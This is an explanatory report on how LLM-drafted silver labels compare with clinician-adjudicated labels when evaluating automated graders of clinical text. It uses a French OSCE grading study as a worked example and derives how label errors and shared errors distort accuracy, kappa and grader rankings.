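# Silver labels in place of clinician adjudication, and what accuracy against them means

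## What silver labels are and why clinician-adjudicated labels are scarce

An automated grader of clinical text is a system, now usually a large language model, that reads a document and judges whether it meets a criterion. For example, it might judge whether the patient's record supports every statement in a hospital discharge summary, or whether the transcript of a practice consultation shows that the student asked when the pain began. To measure how often the grader is right, evaluators run it on items that already have answers and count how many of its judgments match them.

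Reference labels are the answers attached to the items in a dataset. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, defines a reference standard in its glossary as the best available method for establishing the true state of the thing under study, and lists "gold standard" and "ground truth" as synonyms. The best available method can still be wrong. For much clinical text, that method would be review by a panel of clinicians, but often no panel has reviewed the items. Researchers then commonly have a language model draft the labels, and sometimes check the drafts themselves. These are called silver labels. Whether they can replace a panel's labels, and what accuracy against them means, depends a good deal on how each kind is made.

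### How clinicians adjudicate

Clinical trials have a well-developed procedure for adjudicating outcomes. *Adjudication of a primary trial outcome* (Cook, Deane and colleagues, 2024) describes the one for REVISE, an international trial that compares the acid-suppressing drug pantoprazole with placebo in critically ill patients on ventilators. The outcome is clinically important bleeding from the upper gut, which is defined as visible bleeding plus a further sign, such as a fall in blood pressure or a transfusion of two units of blood, "in the absence of other causes". Deciding whether other causes are absent requires judgment.

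The committee began with a calibration exercise in which ten members separately judged ten suspected bleeds, then met by video to compare their reasons and refine the rules. On a second set of ten cases, they agreed on the main outcome 80% of the time. When they judged the first ten again, they agreed on all of them, but this slightly overstates how well the process worked because they had already judged those cases once and could revise their forms before the meeting.

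In the main procedure two adjudicators judge each event from a de-identified package of notes and test results. Neither knows which drug the patient received, which hospital sent the case, or what the other adjudicator decided. If they differ, they talk. If they still differ, a third adjudicator judges the case without seeing the earlier verdicts, and that assessment stands. (Should the third agree with neither, all three discuss the case before the third decides.)

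A clinician-adjudicated label, or gold label, is one that clinicians reached by judging a case independently and settling any disagreement by a set procedure. Independence matters because a clinician who has seen another's verdict may only repeat it, which adds no evidence. Blinding clinicians to where a case came from keeps that knowledge from influencing their answers. The fixed rule for disputes prevents anyone from choosing, case by case, whose view wins.

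Adjudication does not guarantee a correct label. Cook and colleagues concede that nobody has definitively shown it to improve estimates of a treatment's effect, and that bleeding lies on a continuum that the trial divides into two categories.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar procedure to text. The paper tests a system of the same name that checks statements in hospital summaries against the patient's record. The team broke summaries for 100 patients into 13,290 statements. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement as supported by the record, not supported, or not addressed, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the summary. A majority vote settled all but 478 statements, on which all three clinicians disagreed. Two more physicians labelled those, and where they also differed, they discussed the statement with a third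 until they reached consensus. This procedure is lighter than the one in REVISE, where any disagreement leads to a discussion, because VeriFact settled two-to-one splits by majority vote.

### Why such labels are rare

The VeriFact labels took 1,618 hours of clinicians' time, or a little over seven minutes per statement. Each judgment took about two and a half minutes on average, which is quick for a search through a patient's chart. The 25 clinicians were all authors of the study, and most projects don't have that many medically trained authors.

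Hiring clinicians is expensive. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a comparison of language models' triage advice with physicians' judgments, paid doctors $200 an hour in the United States and $125 elsewhere. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, paid expert adjudicators $130 an hour. At that rate, the VeriFact labels would have cost about $210,000. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), Shah, Hines and colleagues had 20 clinicians write scoring rubrics for 823 patient encounters, and estimated that model-written rubrics cost roughly a thousandth as much.

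The scarcity of physician time keeps physician-labelled datasets small. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) point out that computing time can be scaled up in a way that physician time cannot. They observe that fully physician-labelled datasets of medical risk scores hold a few hundred items at most, while MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark for the same task labelled by a model pipeline, holds 11,000.

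Privacy law limits who may see the material, so money alone would not solve the shortage. Chung and colleagues avoided this restriction by using a public, de-identified database from one Boston hospital, but it lacks notes from outside intensive care, and the placeholders that replace names and dates garbled some statements and led to wrong labels. Experts can also be scarce where the material is produced. Huang, Bourgeade and Illina (2026) report in *LLM-Based Data Generation and Clinical Skills Evaluation for Low-Resource French OSCEs* that in France, recordings of practical medical examinations are confidential and fellow students often play the examiner in practice sessions.

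### From raw model output to adjudicated labels

Reference labels can come from an unchecked model, a full clinician panel, or several arrangements in between, and papers do not always make clear which one they used. It helps to distinguish the labelling model, which drafts the reference labels, from the grader, which is the system under test. The same model, or related models, may fill both roles.

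Raw model output is the cheapest reference label. In MedCalc-Bench, GPT-4 extracted the clinical facts from each case report and a script computed the score. Ye and colleagues treat the result as an estimate of the answer a conscientious physician would give, which seems the right way to treat every label discussed here. Raw output can be produced at scale, but it may not be repeatable. In *BioDivergence* (2026), a benchmark of hidden contradictions between biomedical abstracts, a small model relabelled items and matched its own earlier answers 70% of the time.

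Silver labels are called reviewed when the study's authors read the drafts and can change them. A reviewer can catch a misread transcript and hold all the labels to one standard, but review adds no clinical authority unless the authors are clinicians. The review also isn't independent, because the reviewer sees the model's answer before settling on one, and that answer can influence their judgment, an effect called anchoring. A reviewer can err by leaving a wrong label in place (undercorrection) or by changing a right one (overcorrection).

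Clinician review supplies the missing medical knowledge. For *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests AI agents in health-record systems, 11 clinicians checked that model-generated tasks and checkpoints stayed faithful to a specialist's written answer from a real consultation. For part of this work, they approved or rejected an AI agent's proposed edits, shown as before-and-after text. VeriFact also used clinician review for a secondary question, whether each statement was well formed enough to be true or false. A model drafted those labels and a clinician could override them, so one dataset holds labels of two quite different grades. A draft can anchor a clinician's judgment, as it can anyone's.

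When clinicians label independently, they see the item but not the model's answer, so the model's mistakes can no longer affect the label. This is probably the largest single improvement in label quality, but it also raises costs sharply because someone now has to do the reading from scratch. A common compromise is to have clinicians label only a sample. In *OmitEHR* (2026), a study of what model-written hospital summaries leave out, GPT-5-mini labelled sentences from 5,000 admissions, and two clinicians labelled 300 of those sentences without seeing the model's labels or each other's.

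Clinicians often disagree, and two independent sets of labels expose the disagreements without resolving them. Adjudication adds a rule for resolving them. In *ProMedical* (2026), a panel of ten licensed physicians judged which answers from medical models were preferable, and a third senior physician decided whenever the first judgments conflicted. This gives users of the dataset one label per item. If the team also publishes the original votes, users can see which labels were contested.

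This ordering ranks designs by the errors they can catch, but a label from a higher-ranked design is not always more accurate than one from a lower-ranked design. For a criterion as simple as "asks about smoking", a careful author with a written rule may well do better than a tired specialist without one.

### Where the term "silver standard" comes from

The term "silver" predates today's language models and comes from biomedical text mining, where programs called taggers mark the names of genes, diseases and species in research abstracts. Testing a tagger required a corpus marked by hand, known as a gold standard, and these rarely exceeded a few thousand documents. In *The CALBC Silver Standard Corpus for Biomedical Named Entities*, Rebholz-Schuhmann, van Mulligen and colleagues (2010) proposed an approximation to the gold standard. Four research groups ran their own taggers over 150,000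 abstracts, and a program kept each name that at least two taggers had marked in the same stretch of text, allowing for a difference of a minor word.

Taggers built by different people should make different mistakes, so a name that two of them mark is more likely to be real. In CALBC, the mistakes were only partly independent, because all four systems drew on the same reference vocabularies and a bad entry could cause the same mistake in several of them. A grader and a reference label can also be wrong in the same way, and these shared errors are counted as correct.

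*Assessment of NER solutions against the first and second CALBC Silver Standard* (Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2011) reports a public challenge that scored outside teams' taggers against the silver corpus. The measure runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many of a tagger's marks are correct with how many of the names it finds. The top two systems had trained on the corpus and averaged 86 and 85. The best outside tagger that had not trained on it averaged 68, and the four taggers used to build the corpus averaged 76 at most. The top two had learned to reproduce the consensus of those four taggers, and the scores don't show whether they were also better at finding genes.

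The older sense survived for some time. *Generation of Silver Standard Concept Annotations from Biomedical Texts* again required two of four systems to agree. Researchers who use health records to identify patients with a given disease broadened the term further. In *Performance of weakly-supervised electronic health record-based phenotyping methods in rare-outcome settings* (2026), silver labels are stand-ins such as the number of times a diagnosis code appears in a patient's file, with no expert review.

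The meaning shifted again with language models, and a silver label is now very often written by a single model. Silver labels were originally trusted because separately built systems voted on them. This vote is no longer used, though in the better cases a human check has replaced it. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data in online retail, defines silver more strictly, requiring consensus among annotators or a highly reliable automatic procedure, and classes a weak model's output as bronze.

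Silver labels can be used to train a model or to test one, and they are much safer for training, where they can be valuable even if some are wrong. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which reconstructs the histories of mental health patients from their records, one model scored 0.847 against clinician-verified annotations after training on silver labels, and 0.715 after training on the small clinician-verified set alone. The team could establish this only because it had clinician-verified annotations to test on, and a study that tests against silver labels lacks that check.

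### Accuracy and kappa on 100 items

Suppose a grader sorts 100 items into "criterion met" and "criterion not met", and each item also has a reference label of one or the other. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) constructed the counts below in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* to show how measures of agreement behave.

| | Reference: met | Reference: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: met | 85 | 5 | 90 |
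| Grader: not met | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

These calculations assume for now that the reference labels are correct. Prevalence, the share of items that are truly positive, is 90%. Accuracy, the share of items on which the grader and the label match, is (85 + 5)/100, or 90%. Sensitivity, the share of truly positive items that the grader labels correctly, is 85/90, or 94%. Specificity, the share of truly negative items that the grader labels correctly, is 5/10, or 50%. The grader therefore misses half of the failures despite its 90% accuracy, and a program that always answered "met" would also be 90% accurate.

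Cohen's kappa is an attempt to discount agreement of that sort. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The grader and the reference each label 90% of items "met". If they did so at random, they would both label 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items "met" and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% "not met", so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The program that labels every item "met" gets a kappa of zero. If the 100 items had been evenly split, with 45 matches on each side and the same ten mismatches, accuracy would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. In another of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, the two raters agree on 90 positives and no negatives. Accuracy is again 90%, but kappa is −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

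Feinstein and Cicchetti described this paradox in 1990, and it is a problem for kappa as well as accuracy. Kappa varies with prevalence, so a low value may reflect an imbalanced set of items more than a poor grader. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer a different statistic, and Chung and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, partly because it is less sensitive to imbalance. Both statistics come to 0.88 for the table above, and neither shows that the grader missed half the failures. In clinical grading, people usually most want to find the failures, so sensitivity and specificity reported together are more useful than any single figure.

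The arithmetic above assumes that the reference labels are correct. The 90% is observed accuracy, the share of items on which the grader matches the reference label, whatever its source. True accuracy is the share on which the grader matches the label that sound clinician adjudication would give. With silver labels, observed accuracy can be lower or higher than true accuracy, because the grader loses credit when it is right and the label is wrong, and gains credit when both make the same mistake.

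## Grading French medical examinations against reviewed GPT-4o labels

French medical students sit practical examinations called OSCEs (objective structured clinical examinations). In each scenario, called a station, a student plays the physician for seven to ten minutes opposite someone acting as the patient, while an examiner checks whether the student meets a list of criteria, such as asking about allergies or proposing a treatment. Huang and colleagues tested whether a language model small enough to run on affordable in-house hardware could do the examiner's job, and they reported accuracies of around 90%.

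Their study has no clinician labels, so it can't show how often reviewed silver labels are wrong. It is still useful because they are candid about where their labels came from and publish enough numbers to work out what the 90% could mean. A single case can prove that a grader can have respectable accuracy while hardly ever detecting a failure, but estimating how often that happens requires other kinds of evidence.

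### How GPT-4o and the authors made the labels

The team used GPT-4o to write doctor-patient dialogues for ten stations with a total of 179 pass/fail criteria. In the unperturbed version, the simulated doctor was supposed to meet every criterion. For the perturbed version, the team altered nearly half of the criteria before GPT-4o wrote the dialogue, so that the doctor would do some things incompletely. This affected composite criteria most; where the examiner's sheet asked for two things, the doctor might do only one. The grader still had to judge the dialogue against the original sheet.

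GPT-4o then drafted the labels, and the authors reviewed them and corrected some. No medical expert intervened, and no formal procedure settled doubtful cases. Because the reviewers were checking answers GPT-4o had already given, they could have anchored on them. GPT-4o also split composite criteria into simpler ones for some of the tests and was one of the graders.

The labels mark 19 of the 179 criteria (10.6%) as failed in the unperturbed dialogues and 71 (39.7%) in the perturbed ones. These figures may describe GPT-4o's draft labels before the authors corrected them, so the final counts could differ by a few. Neither figure quite fits the plan for the dialogues. The unperturbed doctor was meant to do everything, so the 19 failures mean either that GPT-4o left things out when it wrote the dialogues or that it labelled them too strictly. Each dialogue's plan is evidence about the right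 label that doesn't depend on the labelling model's reading of the text, so the criteria on which plan and label conflict would be the obvious ones to show a clinician first.

### Repeatability and strictness

When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o label the dialogues repeatedly under the same instructions, its labels agreed with a kappa of about 0.9. Kappa fell to 0.66 when they changed only the strictness of the instructions.

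The first result shows that the labels are repeatable, which they must be to be consistently accurate. But a model that misunderstands a criterion will usually repeat the mistake. Geathers, Hicke and colleagues (2025) measured both repeatability and agreement with experts in *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews*, using the same kind of examination. They had models score ten recorded OSCEs on a five-point scale and compared the results with 174 scores that medical educators had agreed on. GPT-4o reproduced its own scores almost perfectly over five runs, with a reliability coefficient of 0.98 out of 1. The four models matched the educators' scores exactly only 27% to 44% of the time according to the abstract, and up to 52% in the detailed results. Matching one of five scores is harder than matching a pass or fail, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate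 the French labels are, but they show that a model can score consistently and still often disagree with experts.

Agreement between different models has the same weakness. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, found that three model judges agreed with one another far more than the human annotators did, but the pattern they shared differed from the humans'.

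The drop to 0.66 seems to merit more attention than the 0.9. The labelling instructions came in a strict mode and a soft mode, which differ in how much a student must do to earn a pass. Suppose the criterion is "asks about smoking". The student asks whether the patient has any habits that affect his health, and the patient replies that he smokes ten cigarettes a day. The student passes under a soft reading, because the question brought out the answer, but fails under a strict one, because it didn't mention tobacco. Both readings are faithful to the transcript but apply different standards, and someone has to decide which one the examination uses.

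Rearranging the formula for kappa shows roughly how many labels depend on that decision. The share of items on which two runs differ is (1 − κ)(1 − p_e), where p_e is again the agreement expected by chance. If both runs fail about 39.7% of the perturbed criteria, 1 − p_e is 0.48. A kappa of 0.9 then means that the runs differ on about 5% of criteria, or 9 of the 179, and a kappa of 0.66 means about 16%, or 29. On the unperturbed set, the same calculation gives about 3 and 12 criteria. These estimates are rough because they assume that the two kappas hold on each set separately. Even so, changing the mode could move an unchanged grader's observed accuracy on the perturbed set by as much as 16 points.

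The authors describe the graders' prompt as similar to the strict mode. If the final labels also follow the strict mode, each grader's score partly reflects the similarity between its instructions and the labelling model's. A medical school with a more generous standard would get different numbers from the same grader. The authors plan to have medical educators calibrate the modes, which is the right remedy, but until then the standard is their own.

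In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models mark two computer-science examinations that pairs of human graders had already marked. On the first, with 570 students, a short preamble telling the model to be a harsh grader pushed 14 of 17 open-weight models out of the range the team counted as usable, and three of them stopped grading altogether. The damage came from two sentences about withholding credit. The preamble's tone mattered little, since models did just as badly when the team replaced "harsh" with "fair" and kept those sentences. Commercial models from three companies became stricter but stayed usable, so GPT-4o might also have been less affected.

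On the second examination, the same preamble made ten of the models worse and seven better, because most models had been marking too generously under the neutral prompt. Habibullah and colleagues had human marks, so they could tell which wording brought a model closer to the right marks. When a stricter prompt lowers accuracy against silver labels, the grader may have become worse or the labels may be lenient.

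Accuracy can also stay level while strictness changes. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort judged whether answers to hard exam questions were correct. All 60 were between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. With the shortest prompt, 81.3% of the errors were wrong answers that the judge had accepted, and with the most detailed prompt that share fell to 52.4%. (Their reference labels came partly from a vote among the same judges, which they acknowledge weakens the accuracy figures.)

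### What the accuracies are worth

For each criterion, a grader in the French study received the criterion and the full transcript, wrote a short justification, quoted supporting evidence, and answered true or false. Huang and colleagues define accuracy as agreement with their reviewed labels, "rather than performance against a clinician-adjudicated gold standard". In this report's terms, they report observed accuracy and make no claim about true accuracy.

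The table gives results for the simplest setting, in which the grader had no worked examples or extra tools. The last row is a baseline, calculated from the failure shares above, for a program that always answers "pass".

| Grader | Unperturbed (%) | Perturbed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| qwen3-32b | 90.50 | 84.36 |
| GPT-4o | 89.94 | 84.92 |
| qwen3-8b | 87.64 | 83.24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.59 | 87.71 |
| deepseek-r1-32b | 83.80 | 83.24 |
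| ministral-8b | 78.77 | 71.51 |
| Always "pass" | 89.4 | 60.3 |

On the unperturbed dialogues, always answering "pass" matches 160 of the 179 labels. GPT-4o matches 161 and qwen3-32b matches 162. Every other grader in the table matches fewer than 160. If the authors' corrections changed even a couple of labels from pass to fail or from fail to pass, the order of the top three could change.

GPT-4o matched 161 of the 179 labels, but its accuracy doesn't show how many of the 19 criteria labelled as failed it identified. If all 18 mismatches were on criteria labelled as failed, it identified only one of the 19. If all 18 were on criteria labelled as passed, it identified all 19 but also failed 18 criteria labelled as passed. Its specificity against these labels could therefore be anything from 5% to 100%.

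The perturbed dialogues are much more informative, even though most of the scores are lower. GPT-4o disagrees with the labels on 27 criteria, out of 71 labelled as failed and 108 as passed. If all 27 were failed criteria, it would still have caught 44 of the 71, or 62%. If all 27 were passed criteria, it would still have recognised 81 of the 108, or 75%. So GPT-4o can clearly tell passed criteria from failed ones, at least as the labels define them, and the 85% is stronger evidence of a working grader than the 90%.

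*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends a measure that would have made this visible. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a program that always answers "pass" scores 50% however many criteria were met. The published counts put GPT-4o's balanced accuracy between 53% and 94% on the unperturbed set and between 81% and 88% on the perturbed one. In one example from *Balanced Accuracy*, two judges look for rule violations in 1,000 model responses, about 8% of which are violations. The judge that finds 57% of the violations has a higher plain accuracy than the one that finds 76%.

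Some of the study's comparisons remain informative when set against a baseline of always answering "pass". Splitting composite criteria into parts raised qwen3-32b from 84.36% to 90.50% on the perturbed set, 54 criteria better than the baseline. This gain is expected because the perturbed dialogues contain many half-completed composite criteria. A two-stage method, in which the model extracts the relevant passages and then judges only those, lowered gpt-oss-20b from 86.59% to 69.27% on the unperturbed set. According to the study, the first stage often missed evidence. A grader that overlooks evidence will tend to fail criteria that the student met, which lowers accuracy substantially when almost all of them were met. The weakest model, llama3.1-8b, scored 54.75% on the perturbed set even with worked examples, below the baseline.

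### How precise the figures are

An accuracy of 90% on the 179 criteria would have a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points either way if the criteria were independent. They aren't, because about 18 criteria share each dialogue. If GPT-4o wrote one dialogue in an odd style, or one station has vaguely worded criteria, a grader may misjudge several of that dialogue's criteria together.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how much grouped items can increase the variation in a score. Across draws of 100 maths problems, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The standard correction for grouping multiplies the margin of error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between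 items in the same group. ρ was 0.74 for the maths templates, since variants of one problem are nearly the same problem, but only 0.037 for programming tasks grouped by the project they came from.

Nobody has published ρ for the French dialogues. Criteria within a station are quite varied, so the lower end of the range seems more plausible. At ρ = 0.037, the margin grows from 4.4 points to 5.6, and at 0.1 it grows to 7.2. These margins are approximate, because the usual formula is unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, as *Position* (2025) argues, and clustering makes it less reliable still. Each configuration was also run only once, with a setting that allows some randomness in the output, so a second run would probably change the scores a little.

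The study's main claim is that mid-size models are comparable to GPT-4o. Because all the graders judged the same dialogues, it is useful to know which criteria each one got wrong. On the unperturbed set, qwen3-32b has 17 mismatches and GPT-4o has 18, but these could be almost the same items or entirely different ones. If they are mostly the same, the two graders really are similar and the labels on those items are worth rechecking; otherwise, the similar totals are largely a coincidence.

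### Why GPT-4o does not match its own labels

GPT-4o scored below 100% against labels it had drafted itself. Huang and colleagues explain the shortfall by saying that manual review corrected some of the drafts, but they don't say how many. If corrections account for the whole shortfall, the authors changed about 18 labels on the unperturbed set and 27 on the perturbed one. GPT-4o's drafts would then have been wrong 10% to 15% of the time by the authors' own standard, which would be a significant finding about silver labels. If the authors changed only a handful, the reference labels are close to raw GPT-4o output.

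Mismatches have at least two other sources. Variation between runs, at a kappa of 0.9, would produce about 3 mismatches on the unperturbed set and 9 on the perturbed one. A difference in strictness between the labelling and grading prompts could produce far more. A full switch between the soft and strict modes would produce about 12 on the unperturbed set, equal to most of the shortfall, and about 29 on the perturbed set, equal to all of it.

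GPT-4o's other scores support the same conclusion. Across prompts and tools, it matched between 142 and 165 of the unperturbed labels. The labels were the same each time, so corrections to them can't explain the spread of 23 criteria. Review very likely caused some of the shortfall, as the authors say, but prompting also had a large effect. Separating the two effects would require knowing how many labels were changed in each direction.

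### Real students and real transcripts

All the results so far come from dialogues that GPT-4o wrote, which may favour graders that handle its style well. Four of the models were therefore also tested on two transcripts from real tutorial sessions, with 38 criteria in total. Qwen3-32b scored 86.97%, GPT-4o 83.47%, qwen3-8b 75.77% and llama3.1-8b 37.25%.

None of these is a possible share of 38, so they must be averages of the two transcripts' separate scores. They fit exactly if one transcript had 17 criteria and the other 21, in which case the models matched 33, 32, 29 and 14 labels. The gap of three and a half points between the top two models is then a difference of one label. llama3.1-8b scored too far below the others for rounding to explain it, and its poor result agrees with the synthetic results. But a teacher played the doctor in both sessions, so most criteria were probably met,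 and always answering "pass" may again have scored well. The paper says that the check should not count as a full validation.

Two of the three authors have since worked on a larger collection, described in *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues, 2026). It contains recordings of 240 practice examinations with 99 sixth-year students. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, judged that the students met 68.57% of the criteria. If that is about right, the pass rate in the perturbed dialogues (60%) is closer to that of real students than the rate in the unperturbed ones (89%). The comparison is loose because the grading standard had changed again. The new prompt asked whether the physician had "mentioned or addressed" each criterion, which sounds closer to the soft mode.

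Bonzi and colleagues also ran a check that needs no labels. They generated dialogues in which the simulated physician received all, half or a quarter of the criteria, and GPT-4o-mini found 87%, 46% and 26% of the criteria met, respectively. This is good evidence that the grader can detect large differences in performance, but it can't show whether individual verdicts are right.

For 67 of the real recordings, the team compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with those of the human evaluators. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical, was 0.41. It rose to 0.85 when the team left out stations that involved analysing documents or talking to someone other than a patient. The evaluators were fellow students, as is common in these practice sessions, so a disagreement doesn't show which side was wrong. The comparison also used each student's total score, so a grader that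 wrongly passes one criterion and wrongly fails another can still get the right total while giving the student the wrong advice about both.

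## What accuracy against imperfect labels measures

The best graders in the French study matched about 90% of the labels, but the labels themselves were probably wrong occasionally. How far a grader's true accuracy can be from its observed accuracy depends on how often the labels are wrong and how often the grader makes the same mistakes. Medical statisticians worked out most of the algebra decades ago for diagnostic tests, because a new test is often compared with an older one that also makes mistakes.

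### Independent errors

Let g be the grader's true accuracy and r the share of reference labels that are right. The simplest case has two assumptions. The label errors are symmetric, meaning that they are as common on criteria the student met as on criteria the student missed. They are also independent of the grader's errors, so knowing that a label is wrong tells you nothing about whether the grader is wrong on the same item. With only two possible answers, the grader matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, and observed accuracy is

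A = gr + (1 − g)(1 − r).

A grader that is right 95% of the time scores 86% when tested against labels that are right 90% of the time. It loses 9.5 points on items where it is right and the label is wrong, and gains 0.5 points on items where both are wrong.

Collecting the terms in g gives

A = (2r − 1)g + (1 − r).

This is a straight line that slopes upward as long as the labels are right more than half the time, so a better grader still gets a higher score. But the gaps between graders shrink. At r = 0.90 they are 80% of their true size, so graders with true accuracies of 95% and 90% score 86% and 82%. At r = 0.75 they are half their true size. If each grader has its own sample of items, telling 86% from 82% takes about three times as many items as telling 95% from 90%.

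The formula also limits a grader's score to r, since even a perfect grader disagrees with every wrong label. Under these assumptions, a grader that scores 90% against labels that are 90% right would have to be perfect, but the assumptions are usually more likely to be wrong.

### Repeated mistakes

Independence can fail simply because some items are harder than others. Suppose that 80 of 100 items are easy, and both the grader and the labels are always right on them. On the other 20, each is right half the time, as if by separate coin tosses. Both are then 90% accurate overall. If their errors were independent, they would match on 82 items and share one error. Although neither copied the other, they actually match on 90 items (the 80 easy ones and half of the hard ones) and share five errors.

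Machine-learning research often assumes that the chance of a label error depends only on the item's true class. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020), which has a theorem linking accuracy against imperfect labels to accuracy against correct ones, makes this assumption. It seems unrealistic for clinical text, since a vague answer about chest pain is harder to label than a clear one.

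A more general formula needs neither assumption. Let s be the share of wrong labels on which the grader makes the same mistake. Those items count in the grader's favour when they shouldn't, and the remaining wrong labels count against it when they shouldn't. The difference between observed and true accuracy is therefore

A − g = (1 − r)s − (1 − r)(1 − s) = (1 − r)(2s − 1).

If the grader repeats half of the labels' mistakes, its observed accuracy equals its true accuracy. If it repeats fewer, the observed accuracy is too low, and if it repeats more, too high. When the grader's errors are independent of the labels' errors, the share it repeats equals its error rate, which is small for a good grader. This is why people often think imperfect labels make results conservative, but that reasoning depends on the errors being independent.

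One can work out the range of possible true accuracies without knowing s. Suppose a grader matches 90 of 100 labels, and 10 of the 100 labels are wrong. If the wrong labels are exactly the 10 mismatches, the grader's true accuracy is 100%. If they are all among the 90 matches, the grader was wrong on those 10 items and on the 10 mismatches, so its true accuracy is 80%.

The general bounds come from the same reasoning. For the lower bound, put all the wrong labels among the matches, which leaves the grader right on A − (1 − r) of the items. For the upper bound, put as many wrong labels as possible among the mismatches. If some mismatches are left over, they are real grader errors, and there are r − A of them. If some wrong labels are left over, they must be shared errors, and there are A − r of those. Hence

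|A + r − 1| ≤ g ≤ 1 − |A − r|,

where the absolute value on the left only matters when A and r add up to less than 1. The table shows what an observed accuracy of 90% could mean for labels of different quality.

| Labels that are right (%) | Lowest true accuracy (%) | Highest true accuracy (%) | True accuracy if errors are independent and symmetric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 95 | 85 | 95 | 94 |
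| 90 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 85 | 75 | 95 | impossible |
| 80 | 70 | 90 | impossible |

The last two rows show that a score above r is a warning sign, because the grader and the labels must share the same errors on at least A − r of the items. Against labels that are 90% right, a grader that scores 97% has a true accuracy of at most 93%, while one that scores 90% could be perfect. Developers who keep tuning a grader against silver labels may eventually teach it the labels' mistakes, much as the top two systems in the CALBC challenge learned to reproduce the consensus of four older taggers.

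Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, derived the narrowest possible bounds on a test's sensitivity and specificity when researchers know the reference's error rates but not how its errors are related to the test's. In one example, which matches the case above, the reference has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the two tests agree 90% of the time. The new test's sensitivity and specificity could then both be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

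He then adds an assumption he calls a tendency to wrongly agree: when the reference is wrong, the new test is at least as likely to repeat the error as to avoid it. This lowers the top of the range from 100% to 90%. The formula for A − g gives the same result, because the assumption means s is at least one half, so true accuracy can't exceed observed accuracy. If a grader repeats most of the mistakes in its labels, its score is therefore an upper limit on its true accuracy.

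Obradović's main application is a rapid antigen test for COVID-19. The reference was a PCR test, which almost always detects the virus if the swab picked any up. When PCR misses an infection, the swab probably contained no virus, and the antigen test, which uses a swab from the same place, will probably miss it too. In the final trial data, the antigen test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections. Assuming that PCR detects 90% of infections and never gives a false positive, Obradović estimated that the true figure was between 20% and 23.9%. Similarly, a grader and a labelling model can make the same error if they read the same transcript. If the transcription software dropped the student's question about allergies, both will fail the student.

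A moderate correlation between the errors of a new test and those of the reference can inflate the new test's observed sensitivity. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the reference detects only half of the true cases and the new test detects 80%. If their errors are independent, the new test's observed sensitivity is the correct 80%. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among people with the disease, the observed sensitivity rises to 96%.

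Dentistry may provide an example. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026) describes two evaluations of the same family of commercial software, which looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth on X-rays. Sensitivity was 92.3% when an expert and a trainee set the reference by reading the same X-rays, and 47.9% when two specialists set it by reading three-dimensional scans. The review presents the contrast as an illustration and doesn't attribute the whole gap to the reference, because the evaluations also differed in design and patients, and the first covered only 60 teeth.

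### When rankings survive

Imperfect labels might seem safe for finding the best grader, since the straight line above preserves the graders' order. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition, for a model that judges the answers of several candidate models without gold labels. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the judge's scores rank the candidates correctly as long as the judge does better than chance and its error rates are the same for every candidate, even if those rates are unknown.

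The result carries over to graders if we treat the reference label as the judge and mark each of a grader's verdicts right when it matches the label and wrong when it doesn't. Scores against the labels then rank graders correctly if a wrong verdict is equally likely to be marked right whichever grader gave it, and a right verdict is equally likely to be marked wrong. This condition fails when one grader shares more of the labels' errors than another. If 90% of the labels are right, a grader with a true accuracy of 90% and independent errors scores 82%, while a grader with a true accuracy of 85% that repeats six in ten of the labels' mistakes scores 87%.

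Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, warn that an imperfect reference can bias the comparison between two medical tests as well as the figures for each one. This is a particular worry when the model that produced the labels is also one of the graders, because it may share more of the labels' errors than the other graders do. In the French study, GPT-4o drafted the labels and then scored about the same as qwen3-32b. If GPT-4o repeats more of the mistakes left in the labels, which seems likely, qwen3-32b may be the better grader.

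Label errors that mostly go in one direction can also reverse a ranking, even if they are independent of the graders' errors once the true answer is known. Suppose that students met 90 of 100 criteria, and a lenient labelling model passes all 90 plus six of the ten failures. A program that always answers "pass" matches 96 labels, while a perfect grader matches 94. The program doesn't look at the transcript, so it can't be copying the labels item by item, but it errs towards passing, as the labels do. The strictness of the labelling instructions, which changed so many of GPT-4o's labels in the French study, can therefore affect which grader ranks first as well as how high the scores are.

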